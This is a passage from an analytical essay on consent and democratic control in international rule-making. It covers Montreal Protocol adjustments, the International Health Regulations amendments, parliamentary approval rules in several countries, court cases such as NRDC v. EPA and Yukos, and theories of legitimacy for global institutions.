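States also responded to terrorist financing outside the Council. In 1989 the G7, a group of leading industrialised countries, set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to combat money laundering. After September 2001 it added recommendations on terrorist financing. The recommendations are not a treaty, but FATF publicly lists countries with weak controls. Helfer reports that banks and rating agencies react quickly to a listing, and that listed governments have rewritten their laws to get off the list. FATF may therefore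 explain some of the compliance with Resolution 1373.

Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, found a similar pattern in terrorist financing, climate change and competition law. He concluded that international law remains largely consensual, but that governments increasingly work around it through informal arrangements or by acting alone, and that the strongest states often dominate. Krisch was examining whether the need for global public goods was pushing states towards binding majority rule. That need could give states a reason to give up the right to refuse, because a public good, such as a stable climate, benefits countries whether or not they help to provide it.

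Competition law has a clear example of a regulator acting alone. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between General Electric and Honeywell, two American companies, after the American authorities had cleared it subject to conditions. The Commission's power over them came from the size of the European market rather than from a treaty.

If Krisch is right, insisting on consent in treaties may protect weaker states less than it seems to. A small country can keep its veto over a treaty while others make the effective rules in a forum where it has no seat. The Montreal Protocol's voting rule gives weaker states more say by comparison, since every party can vote and developing countries can block an adjustment as a group.

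Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"*, doubt that much has been lost. They think consent never seriously restrained powerful states, which could shape treaties to suit themselves and obtain weaker states' formal agreement. They quote the lawyer Joseph Weiler, who compares such agreement to clicking "I Agree" on Microsoft's terms, where a user has little practical choice but to accept. *From Contract to Status*, another reply to Krisch, likewise describes power as a hidden part of the postwar treaty system. The developing countries that accepted the WTO's intellectual property rules are a good example, though they would count as having consented under Helfer's definition.

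Benvenisti and Downs also see an advantage in the more open use of power. Once a powerful government can no longer present its policy as something everyone agreed to, critics can press it for reasons and for a chance to be heard. They accept that the new procedures may mainly legitimise power, but argue that these procedures still bring in some neglected interests. They think Krisch has not shown that most states have less influence in these settings than in ordinary treaty-making.

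Finally, they warn that the trend may not be permanent. They attribute much of it to President Bush's preference for voluntary partnerships over treaties, and expect a declining power to favour formal institutions to preserve its influence. One of their examples was the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement then under negotiation. They feared the United States would use it to impose strict drug patents on poorer countries. The United States signed the agreement in 2016 but withdrew the following year. The other eleven countries went ahead without it and suspended many of the intellectual property rules the United States had wanted. This outcome supports their view that American power was behind the earlier consent, but not their expectation that a declining power would hold on to treaties.

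### Did the parties consent in advance?

A different objection to Helfer is that Montreal adjustments are consensual. Robin Churchill and Geir Ulfstein, writing on the bodies that environmental treaties set up, trace such powers to the treaty that each party ratified. Jutta Brunnée, who has studied the conferences where parties take these decisions, also sees consent as changing its role rather than disappearing. On this view, a government consents to a procedure that then produces the duties. *Collective Decision Making in International Governance* describes these conferences as essentially international legislatures, but states had to join them first.

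Helfer quotes the German lawyer Christian Tomuschat, who calls advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction", because a state that accepts a procedure has not accepted whatever comes out of it. Helfer himself replies more practically that a state may break a new duty it dislikes, even if it once agreed to the procedure. He could be right about how states behave even if Churchill and Ulfstein are right about the law.

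Consent in advance is more convincing when a government could foresee roughly what it might have to do, and when it can leave before a decision binds it.

| Decision | What a joining state could foresee | Can it leave in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | Tighter limits on named chemicals, with elimination as the final aim | Often not: leaving takes a year, and most of the 1995 adjustments took effect in eight months |
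| New entry in the chemical weapons lists | More declarations and inspections, related to weapons it has already given up | Yes, but only by declaring that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests |
| General duty from the Security Council | Almost anything the Council considers necessary for peace | No: resolutions can bind at once, and the UN Charter has no exit clause |

By this standard, Tomuschat's objection is weak when applied to adjustments. It is especially weak for states that joined the Montreal Protocol later, because they could see how the parties had used the power. The objection would be stronger if the parties could also add chemicals by adjustment.

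The argument is much weaker for Resolutions 1373 and 1540. In 1945 governments accepted a Council that would respond to threats to peace, and few can have expected it to tell them what to put in their criminal codes. They also had little room to bargain. Helfer notes that smaller states at the founding conference in San Francisco worried about the Council's powers but won only minor concessions, because staying out of the UN was not a realistic option.

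A state with a right to leave still consents to some extent, since it has chosen to stay. But that choice means little if leaving would harm the state more than any rule the others might adopt. Indonesia announced in January 1965 that it was leaving the UN and was back by September 1966. A state that left the Montreal Protocol would face trade bans. The harm from leaving makes a state comply with decisions it opposed, so it also makes the state's consent less free. Opt-outs avoid this problem because the state can refuse one decision and keep its membership.

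Tacit acceptance gives a government a second chance to refuse after it has seen the new rule, so there is less need to rely on consent given in advance. But silence may only mean that a ministry was too busy to answer.

### Withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

Governments have recently been more willing to leave treaties than Helfer expected. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Convention in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026, citing the threat from Russia. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the UN climate convention. The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect the same month.

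Majority rule does not explain these withdrawals. The five European states had freely ratified the mine ban, and nobody had tightened it over their objection. The Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target. Japan's departure from the whaling convention in 2019 fits Helfer's concern better, because Japan had spent decades in dispute with a majority that wanted no commercial whaling. Having consented to a treaty evidently doesn't keep a state in it once its government or security changes. Leaving is also a more realistic alternative to breaking the rules for powerful or frightened states than Helfer suggested.

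The slowdown in treaty-making is harder to judge. In 2014, Benvenisti and Downs responded to work by Joost Pauwelyn and colleagues on stagnation in international law. They accepted that stagnation might describe recent trends but pointed to opposing ones. Both kinds of trend are still visible, as the Pandemic Agreement is stalled but the high seas treaty entered into force in January 2026.

The high seas treaty is also a recent example of how much consent governments are willing to give up. If its parties can't reach consensus on a protected area, three quarters of those voting can create one. The decision binds every party after 120 days, except those that object within that time. An objecting party must give reasons, and only specified grounds are allowed, such as that it cannot practicably comply. It must also, as far as practicable, take alternative measures with an equivalent effect.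 The objection lapses after three years unless the party renews it.

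## How can parliaments and courts control duties that change without ratification?

A parliament that approves a treaty with an adjustment or tacit acceptance procedure may vote only once, while officials at meetings abroad keep changing what the treaty requires. The US Senate, for example, approved the Montreal Protocol in 1988 and did not need to vote again on the later adjustments that turned the protocol's 50 per cent cut in CFCs into a ban.

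Such a new duty can bind a state under international law even if domestic law doesn't require the state's companies, officials and courts to follow it. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can't use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. Article 46 makes an exception only if the state's consent manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule on who may conclude treaties. So a parliament or court that objects only after a change has become binding may be able to keep it out of domestic law, but the state will probably be in breach of the treaty.

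### The American lawsuit over methyl bromide

In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed by adjustment that industrialised countries would stop producing and consuming the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses that the parties accepted as critical. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed applications from users and asked for about 10,000 tonnes for 2005. The parties deadlocked over the exemptions in November 2003, so they held an extra meeting the following March. There they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could be new production and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They also told governments to apply conditions from an earlier decision, which accepted new production only if stocks were insufficient and users had taken all feasible steps to reduce their need for methyl bromide.

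The EPA issued a rule allowing the full amounts, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. NRDC objected that stocks seemed to be at least as large as the American allocation for 2005, that the rule let other users draw on those stocks, and that the EPA had not checked whether 8,942 tonnes was the minimum. The Clean Air Act allows exemptions only if they are consistent with the Protocol, and NRDC argued that this requirement covered the parties' decisions too. The EPA replied that it had kept to the agreed tonnages and that the rest of the decisions merely encouraged governments to act.

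The ruling was *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The court accepted that NRDC could sue, because the extra ozone loss would probably give two to four of its nearly half a million members skin cancer. But it held that the parties' decisions were not law that a federal court could enforce. The Protocol contains no conditions for critical uses, so the decisions filled a gap in its text rather than interpreting it. The judges imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, under which diplomats later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. The court reasoned that nobody would say this agreement had changed American law.

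The court also reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. It avoided ruling on whether that would be constitutional by treating the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiating. A week after the ruling, Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) noted that the suggestion of a constitutional problem had attracted most of the attention among lawyers. A concurring judge stressed that the holding was narrow and did not settle whether American courts must follow the judgments of international tribunals.

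"Political commitments" is probably too weak a term for part of what the parties decided. The Protocol bans methyl bromide except to the extent that the parties permit it, so their decision determines how much a country may use without breaking the treaty. The EPA had stayed within the tonnage the parties permitted, but if it had allowed 12,000 tonnes, a court might have found a violation of the Protocol's own ban, and therefore of the Clean Air Act.

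The EPA continued to follow the parties' decisions through its own rules. *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2006), its rule on exemptions for 2006, drew its authority from the Clean Air Act and reflected the parties' recent decisions.

### How the Clean Air Act deals with adjustments

Both sides agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments, which change the Protocol's limits under Article 2(9). The decisions applied an exception that the Protocol already contained. The difference matters in American law because the Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include adjustments that the parties adopt, and the exemption decisions had no such basis in the statute.

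Section 606 of the Act also requires the EPA to issue a stricter domestic schedule if the parties adopt a Protocol schedule faster than the Act's. The EPA must first publish a proposal and invite comments. In the 1990 version of the Act, Congress set a 2000 deadline for ending most CFC production. The parties then moved their own deadline to 1996, and in December 1993 the EPA issued a rule with the earlier date.

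The parties' adjustments can tighten the limits that apply under the Act but can't loosen them, because the Act's own schedule still applies wherever it is stricter. Companies can also comment on the domestic rule and challenge it in court. But the EPA can't refuse to tighten the schedule, so the parties still largely determine what the rule requires. The D.C. Circuit's worry about handing lawmaking power to an international body therefore applies to adjustments as well, and arguably more strongly. The best answer is that Congress chose to follow adjustments for a limited group of chemicals and can reverse that choice.

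The US Congress partly limited the domestic effect of later changes to the Montreal Protocol's rules on methyl bromide. The EPA had planned to end production in 2001, earlier than the Protocol required. In 1998 Congress told the agency to follow the Protocol's schedule instead, and to be no stricter than the schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998". By fixing a date, Congress avoided committing itself to whatever the parties agreed later.

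### Approval rules in the Netherlands, Britain and Germany

Under Article 91 of the Dutch constitution, treaties need parliament's approval, but a statute makes exceptions. One covers treaties that last no more than a year and impose no major financial obligations. Another covers treaties that only carry out an earlier treaty which parliament has approved. According to a ministerial letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, the government normally just lays changes to these implementing treaties before parliament. Either house, or a fifth of its members, then has 30 days to demand a full approval procedure. A minority can therefore force a debate and a vote, but it can't defeat the change by itself.

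In Britain, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the government to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, the government must explain why it still wants to ratify the treaty, then wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can block the treaty indefinitely by repeating this vote. The House of Lords can only delay ratification. In January 2024 the Lords voted that the government should not yet ratify an asylum agreement with Rwanda, and the government ratified it three months later.

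This rule applies only when the government consents through a formal act, such as depositing a document of ratification. Under tacit acceptance, Britain consents by staying silent, so an amendment can become binding without the 21 days starting. Some amendments also enter domestic law automatically, because since 2015 British ministers have been able to write shipping regulations that refer to international rules as amended from time to time.

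In April 1999 NATO's leaders adopted a new strategic concept, which added crisis operations beyond collective defence. The PDS, a left-wing party in the Bundestag, argued that the German government had in effect changed the NATO treaty and needed parliament's approval. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court disagreed in November 2001, holding that a government may help to develop a treaty without a new vote as long as it stays within the programme that parliament approved and the alliance continues to serve peace. As a further safeguard, the Bundestag must separately approve the deployment of German troops in armed operations.

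The court was stricter about the European Union's Lisbon Treaty in June 2009. That treaty lets governments change parts of the EU's founding treaties by simplified procedures, and replace unanimous decisions with majority votes in some areas. For some of these changes, it gives national parliaments six months to object. The court held that the right to object was not enough and that Germany's representative could agree only if parliament had first passed a law. It accepted the treaty itself but stopped Germany from completing ratification until parliament had strengthened its own powers, which parliament did in less than three months.

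The next table compares what happens if parliament does nothing.

| Type of change | Result of parliament's silence |
|---|---|
| Netherlands: change to a treaty that carries out an earlier one | The government can accept the change after 30 days |
| Britain: treaty that needs ratification | The government can ratify after 21 sitting days |
| Britain: amendment by tacit acceptance | The amendment binds Britain unless the government objects |
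| Germany: simplified change to the EU treaties | The government can't agree to the change |

The German rulings are compatible because they concerned very different changes. NATO's strategic concept created no new legal duties, whereas the Lisbon procedures could remove Germany's veto over laws that apply directly to its citizens. A Montreal adjustment falls between the two. It changes a legal duty, but parliament could foresee the likely range of adjustments when it approved the Protocol, so the 2001 NATO ruling would probably be the closer precedent.

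### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations, which require states to detect outbreaks and report those that could spread across borders, provide the best recent evidence of how opt-out deadlines and parliaments interact. The World Health Assembly can adopt such regulations by a simple majority, and they then bind each WHO member that does not reject them or make a reservation in time. If a third of the other states object to a reservation, the Assembly can block it as incompatible with the regulations' purpose. A state can reject the regulations without anyone's agreement and withdraw its rejection at any time.

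States originally had 18 months from WHO's notice to reject an amendment, which took effect after 24 months. In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad package of amendments in response to Covid-19. When the Assembly met four months later, it could agree only on a faster timetable for future amendments, under which states would have 10 months to reject them and they would take effect after 12.

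The faster timetable itself had to go through the old procedure, so it took effect on 31 May 2024. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected it. New Zealand said it needed more time to consider the changes. Slovakia objected to the shorter deadlines themselves, because it wanted time to check whether later amendments fitted its constitution. The Dutch government had no objection but had run out of time. Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2024), the government's explanation to the lower house, gives the dates:

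| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2022 | WHO notifies states of the changes |
| 6 June 2023 | The government lays them before parliament |
| 21 June 2023 | Thirty members of the 150-seat lower house demand express approval |
| 1 December 2023 | Deadline for rejecting the changes |

The Dutch government rejected the changes to the International Health Regulations in August 2023 so that parliament could vote on them, and promised to withdraw the rejection if parliament approved them. The lower house approved them in January 2026 (Tweede Kamer, *Stemming Goedkeuring aangenomen wijzigingen van de Internationale Gezondheidsregeling*, 2026). At the end of June, the government was still answering a second round of questions from the upper house (Eerste Kamer, *Nota naar aanleiding van het tweede verslag*, 2026).

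In *Motie van het lid Van Meetelen* (2025), opposition member Van Meetelen asked the government to reject the new timetable permanently. She argued that nobody had shown the old deadline to be a problem in practice, and that international agreements should not weaken democratic control. The Dutch experience partly supports her argument, since even 18 months was too short for a full vote. But the government had used 12 of those 18 months before parliament saw the text. Under a 10-month deadline, the same delay would have left parliament with nothing to decide, because the period would have ended two months before it received the changes.

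In the meantime, governments had proposed more than 300 substantive amendments. The Assembly adopted a much shorter set by consensus on 1 June 2024, the day after the faster timetable took effect. These amendments create a "pandemic emergency" as the highest level of alert and require each state to name an authority to coordinate how it carries out the regulations. They also set up a committee of the parties and a mechanism to coordinate funding. WHO sent its notice on 19 September 2024, which gave most states until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments.

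Eleven states did so. Seven of them (Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines) explained that they had to complete domestic procedures, usually a vote in parliament. Several said they supported the amendments, and Germany told WHO that it greatly regretted having to reject them. Its health ministry had been able to draft an ordinance for the new timetable (Bundesministerium für Gesundheit, *Dritte Verordnung zur Änderung der Internationalen Gesundheitsvorschriften (2005) (IGV)*, 2024), but the substantive changes needed legislation.

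Austria's rejection came days after an argument in parliament. The Nationalrat's *Nie wieder Coronaregime* (2025) records that on 9 July Gerhard Kaniak of the opposition Freedom Party complained that the government was accepting far-reaching duties without any public or parliamentary debate. The house voted down his motion against the amendments, according to the Nationalrat's *Abstimmung* (2025). WHO received the rejection on 17 July, and the government described it as preliminary until parliament had approved the amendments.

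Instead of rejecting the amendments, at least eight other governments, including those of France, Ireland and South Africa, used a clause that gives a state up to 12 more months to adjust its laws. Switzerland's government accepted the amendments with a reservation about managing misinformation. Swiss campaigners had petitioned for parliament to decide, gathering 31,287 signatures, according to the National Council's *Bericht der Kommission für soziale Sicherheit und Gesundheit vom 20. Juni 2024* (2024).

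*The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024) describes how the United States helped start the revision and endorsed the result. A year later, the new administration rejected it. According to the US health department's statement, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the amendments would let WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. The amended text does not support this, because it still defines WHO's recommendations on such measures as non-binding advice. Congress did not vote on either decision, since a right to opt out gives control to whoever may use it, and in the United States that was the president.

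Three versions of the regulations were in force in 2026, according to Shideed and Barragán Montes in *Update from the World Health Organization*.

| Latest changes in force | Number of states | Which states |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 amendments | 184 | All the others |
| 2022 timetable | 9 | Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, the Philippines, the United States |
| 2014 change on yellow fever vaccination | 4 | Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Slovakia |

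Germany has withdrawn its rejection of the 2024 amendments, and Canada has since done the same. Nine rejections remain, by Argentina, Austria, Brazil, the Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States.

Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had kept the old timetable, so they had until 19 March 2026 to reject the 2024 amendments, which would otherwise bind them from 19 September. The Dutch government still had to submit those amendments to parliament in the spring of 2026, according to the Eerste Kamer (2026).

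The shorter deadline brought the amendments into force a year earlier for most states, but it led several supporters to reject them. It is unclear what a WHO declaration of a pandemic emergency would mean for states that have not accepted the term. Still, rejections of this kind do less harm than they seem to, because each one returns a single state to ordinary ratification without holding up the others.

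### Yukos and the limits of provisional application

Provisional application raises a similar problem, because a government can begin applying a treaty before parliament approves it. In 1994, Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, but never ratified it. Under Article 45, signatories apply the treaty provisionally as far as this is consistent with their constitutions, laws and regulations.

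The oil company Yukos went bankrupt in 2006 after Russia imposed enormous tax demands and auctioned off its main subsidiary. Its majority shareholders took Russia to arbitration under the treaty, and in 2014 a tribunal in The Hague awarded them more than $50 billion. The tribunal reasoned that Russian law allowed provisional application in general, so Russia had to apply the whole treaty, including the clause on arbitration.

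Russia argued that each clause had to be compatible with Russian law, and that only parliament could let investors take such disputes to international arbitration. The Hague District Court agreed in 2016 and annulled the awards. An appeal court reinstated them in 2020 because it thought the limit excluded a clause only if domestic law barred applying it provisionally. Russia's Constitutional Court sided with the Russian government that December, but the Dutch Supreme Court accepted the appeal court's reading in 2021 and dismissed Russia's final appeal in October 2025.

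In 2009, Russia ended its provisional application of the Energy Charter Treaty by announcing that it would not join. But investments made before then keep their protection for 20 years, so a treaty that the Russian parliament never approved can create liabilities until 2029. A general reference to national constitutions in a treaty evidently gives parliaments little certainty. Drafters could instead require each government to list, when it signs, the clauses it can't apply without parliament's approval.

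### Which safeguards work?

| Safeguard | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded mandate | Adjustments cover only chemicals already in the Protocol | Courts may read a broad mandate generously, as with NATO |
| Notice to parliament | Dutch rule on laying treaty changes | Useless if the government waits too long |
| Time to object | Ten months under the health regulations | The government may hold the right, not parliament |
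| Expiry date | Dutch exception for treaties of up to a year | Duties may lapse while still needed |
| Separate domestic legislation | Clean Air Act | Refusing to legislate can put the state in breach |

A bounded mandate is the most useful of these for adjustments, because a party can't opt out of an adjustment once it is adopted. If parliament also wants a say over individual adjustments, it has to instruct the government before the meeting. Denmark's parliament does this for EU laws. Ministers present their negotiating position to a committee and can't proceed if a majority opposes it. Proposed adjustments to the Montreal Protocol circulate six months before the meeting, which leaves enough time for a similar procedure.

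Under tacit acceptance, parliament needs both notice of a change and enough time to object. Suppose states have ten months to object, the government must inform parliament within one month, and members then have another month to demand a vote. That leaves eight months for the vote. The Dutch lower house took more than a year over its bill on the health regulations, so it would need a faster procedure, such as a single vote without amendments. Otherwise the government would again have to reject a change it supports.

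Expiry dates make parliament reconsider a power even if nobody complains about it. They work better for the authority to accept future changes than for the duties themselves. If that authority lapses, existing limits stay in force and companies can still plan around them, but parliament must vote again before officials can accept stricter ones. For a treaty like the Montreal Protocol, whose adjustments bind every party, this would work only if the treaty let a state stop accepting new adjustments without leaving.

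## Can international rules made quickly be legitimate?

A government can follow its constitution, consult parliament in time and still end up with an international rule that people consider illegitimate. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish two meanings of "legitimate" in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule, meaning that it is justified in making rules and trying to get others to comply, and that they have some reason to comply even with a rule they dislike. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe it has this right.

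An institution can have a right to its powers even if people don't believe it does. In 2025, the US health department falsely claimed that new rules let the WHO order lockdowns. If Americans believed this, the WHO became less legitimate in the sociological sense, though it had done nothing to lose its right. People can also support an institution that uses powers it has no right to. Surveys can measure only whether people believe an institution has a right to its powers.

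### Participation, results and the process in between

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf uses Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people to distinguish two kinds of legitimacy. A rule can be acceptable because those affected had a fair part in making it (*input legitimacy*, or government by the people) or because it solves the problem it was made for (*output legitimacy*, or government for the people).

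Scharpf (1998) points out that "the people" are individuals and groups whose interests may conflict, not a single body. One answer is to seek the widest possible agreement among them. *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) describes democratic input in the EU as weak, but argues that the EU generally avoids legitimacy problems because it only adopts policies with broad support among governments. This approach fails when governments can't agree on how to address a problem that none of them can solve alone.

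Vivien Schmidt, who also studies the EU, added *throughput legitimacy*, the quality of the process that turns input into output. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt 2019) lists five criteria for it: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt 2012) argues that a bad process can also undermine the other two kinds of legitimacy. If officials who set a pollution limit take bribes from a manufacturer, people have reason to doubt both that their comments counted and that the limit is strict enough. Haste can damage the process even when every state is represented, for example if delegates get the draft the night before they must decide on it.

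Buchanan and Keohane wanted a standard for global institutions that people could share despite disagreeing about justice. They don't think the consent of states is enough. Many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democracies counts for more, but a weak democracy can hardly afford to stay out of the WTO. Voters also have very little influence over what officials in a distant organisation do, and people in other countries have none. Democracy on a world scale isn't feasible either. Buchanan and Keohane therefore presume that an institution needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, and add three criteria:

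- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution does not persist in violating basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit:** it provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do significantly better.
- **Institutional integrity:** its conduct does not depart badly from its own procedures and goals. In the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, for instance, more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government and its associates.

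The better an institution meets these criteria, the stronger its claim to legitimacy, but there is no fixed threshold. An institution that fails one or two could still be legitimate if there were no feasible alternative, doing without it would be bad enough, and it had the means and the will to correct the failure. People who want to make rules quickly can easily invoke this exception in a crisis, because doing without the institution usually looks bad then.

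Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets the criteria. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want institutions to publish information and give public reasons for their more important policies, so that critics can respond. They also want critics to be able to challenge the standards themselves, including who answers to whom. In their view, people should presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information.

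### What can go wrong when governments hurry

Fewer governments can take part in a negotiation called at short notice. A large foreign ministry can send lawyers and reactor engineers to Vienna for a month, while a small one may have nobody to spare. Nearly half of the IAEA's members sent no experts to the talks on the Chernobyl conventions, and the drafts were already settled when the conference met in September.

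Haste also favours whoever already has a text. The Chernobyl conventions and the Security Council's 2001 resolution on terrorist financing both relied on existing texts. Other governments can ask for changes but have little time to propose a different approach. But experts had spent years on the IAEA guidelines behind the Chernobyl conventions, without a crisis to rush them, so the guidelines were probably better than anything governments could have written from scratch in the summer of 1986. Preparing a text in advance makes haste less harmful, provided the preparation was open to different views.

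Legislatures have the least influence, since they usually see a text only after governments have agreed on it. In the euro crisis, some parliaments also lost control over later laws. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, describes how the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF set the conditions for emergency loans. Governments close to default could not realistically refuse. From 2015, Greece had to let these institutions review and potentially veto economic and financial bills in order to receive further money.

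### What delay costs

While governments keep negotiating, the old rules stay in force, or there are no rules at all. That outcome also needs justifying, because it harms some people who had no say in it. For example, a slower phase-out of CFCs would have exposed people to more ultraviolet light, and many of them had not been born when the Montreal Protocol was agreed in 1987.

A hypothetical pollutant kills 100 people a month. A treaty agreed now would prevent 60 of those deaths each month. After another year of talks, with more states taking part and better evidence, governments could agree on a treaty that prevents 80.

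| Time from now | Deaths prevented by the quick treaty | Deaths prevented by the slow treaty | Deaths prevented by a quick treaty improved after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 720 | 0 | 720 |
| 2 years | 1,440 | 960 | 1,680 |
| 4 years | 2,880 | 2,880 | 3,600 |
| 10 years | 7,200 | 8,640 | 9,360 |

The slow treaty takes four years to catch up with the quick one, and never does if governments improve the quick one after a year. The case for speed therefore depends heavily on whether governments can and would revise the rule. If a quick treaty removes the pressure for a better one, as Kimball and Boese think the partial test ban did, waiting may save more lives in the long run.

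The example also assumes that everybody knows the numbers. When governments adopt a rule, they can only forecast its results, and the people who say it is urgent may be the ones who want the new powers. Results can't justify a rule until there is some evidence that it works, which is a good reason to set a date for reviewing it.

### Do citizens care more about procedure or results?

For *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019), Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. They asked people to rate their confidence in the UN on military conflict, the UN on climate change and the IMF from 0 to 10. A randomly chosen control group only answered the questions. The others first read a short favourable statement about the organisation, for example that the UN holds its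 meetings about military conflicts in public. About 820 people read each type of statement.

| What the statement praised | Procedure or results | Increase in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on democracy within countries | Results | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.46 |
| Transparent decision-making | Procedure | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | Results | 0.38 |
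| Effective problem-solving | Results | 0.37 |
| Equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.26 |

All six effects were statistically significant, but none was much more than half a point. The average was 0.38 points for statements about procedure and 0.43 for statements about results, so people seem to care about both. Efficiency, which includes making decisions quickly, counts here as good procedure. It raised confidence more than an equal say did, though the gaps between the effects are probably too small to rank them reliably. Respondents also didn't have to choose between a quick decision and an equal say, as governments do in a crisis.

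The effects varied by organisation and issue. For the IMF, every statement except the one about an equal say had a significant effect. For the UN, only the two statements about democracy did when the issue was military conflict, and none did when it was climate change. *Communication about Procedure and Performance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) used the same design and added four regional organisations, including the EU and the African Union. It again found that both procedure and results mattered. A wider range of qualities mattered in the Philippines and the United States than in Germany and South Africa.

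In another experiment, closer to the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority*, asked about 1,600 people in Germany and as many in the United States about climate institutions with different amounts of power. Majority voting between countries and automatic application of decisions at home did not, on average, significantly change how legitimate respondents found the institution, even though they understood that their country would lose some control. But people's views on climate institutions may just be hard to shift, since none of the statements in the 2016 survey had a significant effect when the topic was climate change. Other experiments in Germany and the United States found that people had less confidence in organisations with extensive authority over their members.

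What governments tell their citizens probably matters more to an international organisation's legitimacy than the details of its voting rule. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations*, a survey experiment with almost 10,000 people in three countries, found that messages from national governments and civil society groups had stronger effects than messages from the organisations themselves, and that criticism was more effective than praise. These results suggest that an outvoted government that attacks a decision can badly damage the organisation's standing among its own citizens, whatever the decision's merits.

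### When do organisations give emergency powers back?

Results are the usual justification for exceptional powers in a crisis, but that justification weakens once the crisis is over. Kreuder-Sonnen studies what he calls authority leaps, in which an international organisation suddenly exceeds its normal powers and says an emergency requires it. During the 2003 outbreak of the lung disease SARS, for example, the WHO issued travel warnings for affected regions without prior authority, which harmed China and Canada, among other countries.

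Such powers have often become permanent. In 2005 the WHO's members revised the International Health Regulations to let the WHO's Director-General declare an international emergency and recommend measures. The Security Council has kept legislating for all states since 2001. In the euro crisis, governments amended the EU treaties to allow a permanent rescue fund, and the EU's highest court approved it.

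Kreuder-Sonnen gives several reasons for this pattern. The most powerful members usually supported the emergency measures, often because others bore most of the burden. An organisation can cite its first use of a power as a precedent. Reversing a decision tends to require a large majority, so a minority can keep the power in place.

Some powers have nevertheless been cut back. In E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, Kreuder-Sonnen compares the Security Council's legislation with its blacklists of terrorism suspects. People on the blacklists could have their assets frozen with no way to appeal. Human rights groups, lawyers and some governments objected, and in 2008 the EU's highest court struck down European measures that implemented the sanctions. The Council then gradually improved the procedure. The WHO also lost some of its authority after critics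 attacked its handling of the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both the legislation and the blacklists, so their power can't explain why only the blacklists were cut back. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that powers survive if their defenders can persuade others that the powers are proportionate. In 2004 many people still feared terrorism, and the legislation mainly restricted states. By the time the dispute over the blacklists peaked, between 2006 and 2012, the fear had receded, and the lists denied individuals basic rights that almost everyone accepts.

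This is plausible, but people on the blacklists could also challenge the European measures in court, whereas a government that disliked the legislation had nowhere to take its complaint. The court judgments may have influenced the Council more than the quality of the arguments did. Kreuder-Sonnen tested his explanation on only four other cases, in the EU and the WHO, so it is hard to separate the two influences.

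An expiry date makes a Security Council resolution easier to end. A resolution without one stays in force until the Council repeals it, and any permanent member can veto the repeal. If the resolution has an expiry date, any permanent member can end it by vetoing its renewal. Members might not use that veto, though. The Council has kept renewing the committee that oversees Resolution 1540, for example.

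Writing the rules before a crisis may also help. Fernández Arribas (2024), in *Regulating European emergency powers*, argues that the EU's lack of a comprehensive emergency framework encouraged its institutions to improvise, and recommends regulating these powers. However, Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, in *Securitization and emergency governance in global health*, warn that having emergency powers can lead an organisation to treat more problems as emergencies, and discuss ways to contain such powers. An organisation with emergency powers can also do too little. Verfassungsblog (2020) criticised the WHO for shirking a leading role early in the Covid-19 pandemic, even though it already had emergency tools.

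Kreuder-Sonnen concludes that proportionality can justify only truly exceptional powers, and that permanent ones need some form of democratic approval. This objection has little force against the Chernobyl conventions or the Montreal adjustments, because governments wrote the IAEA's tasks and the parties' adjustment power into treaties and then consented to them.

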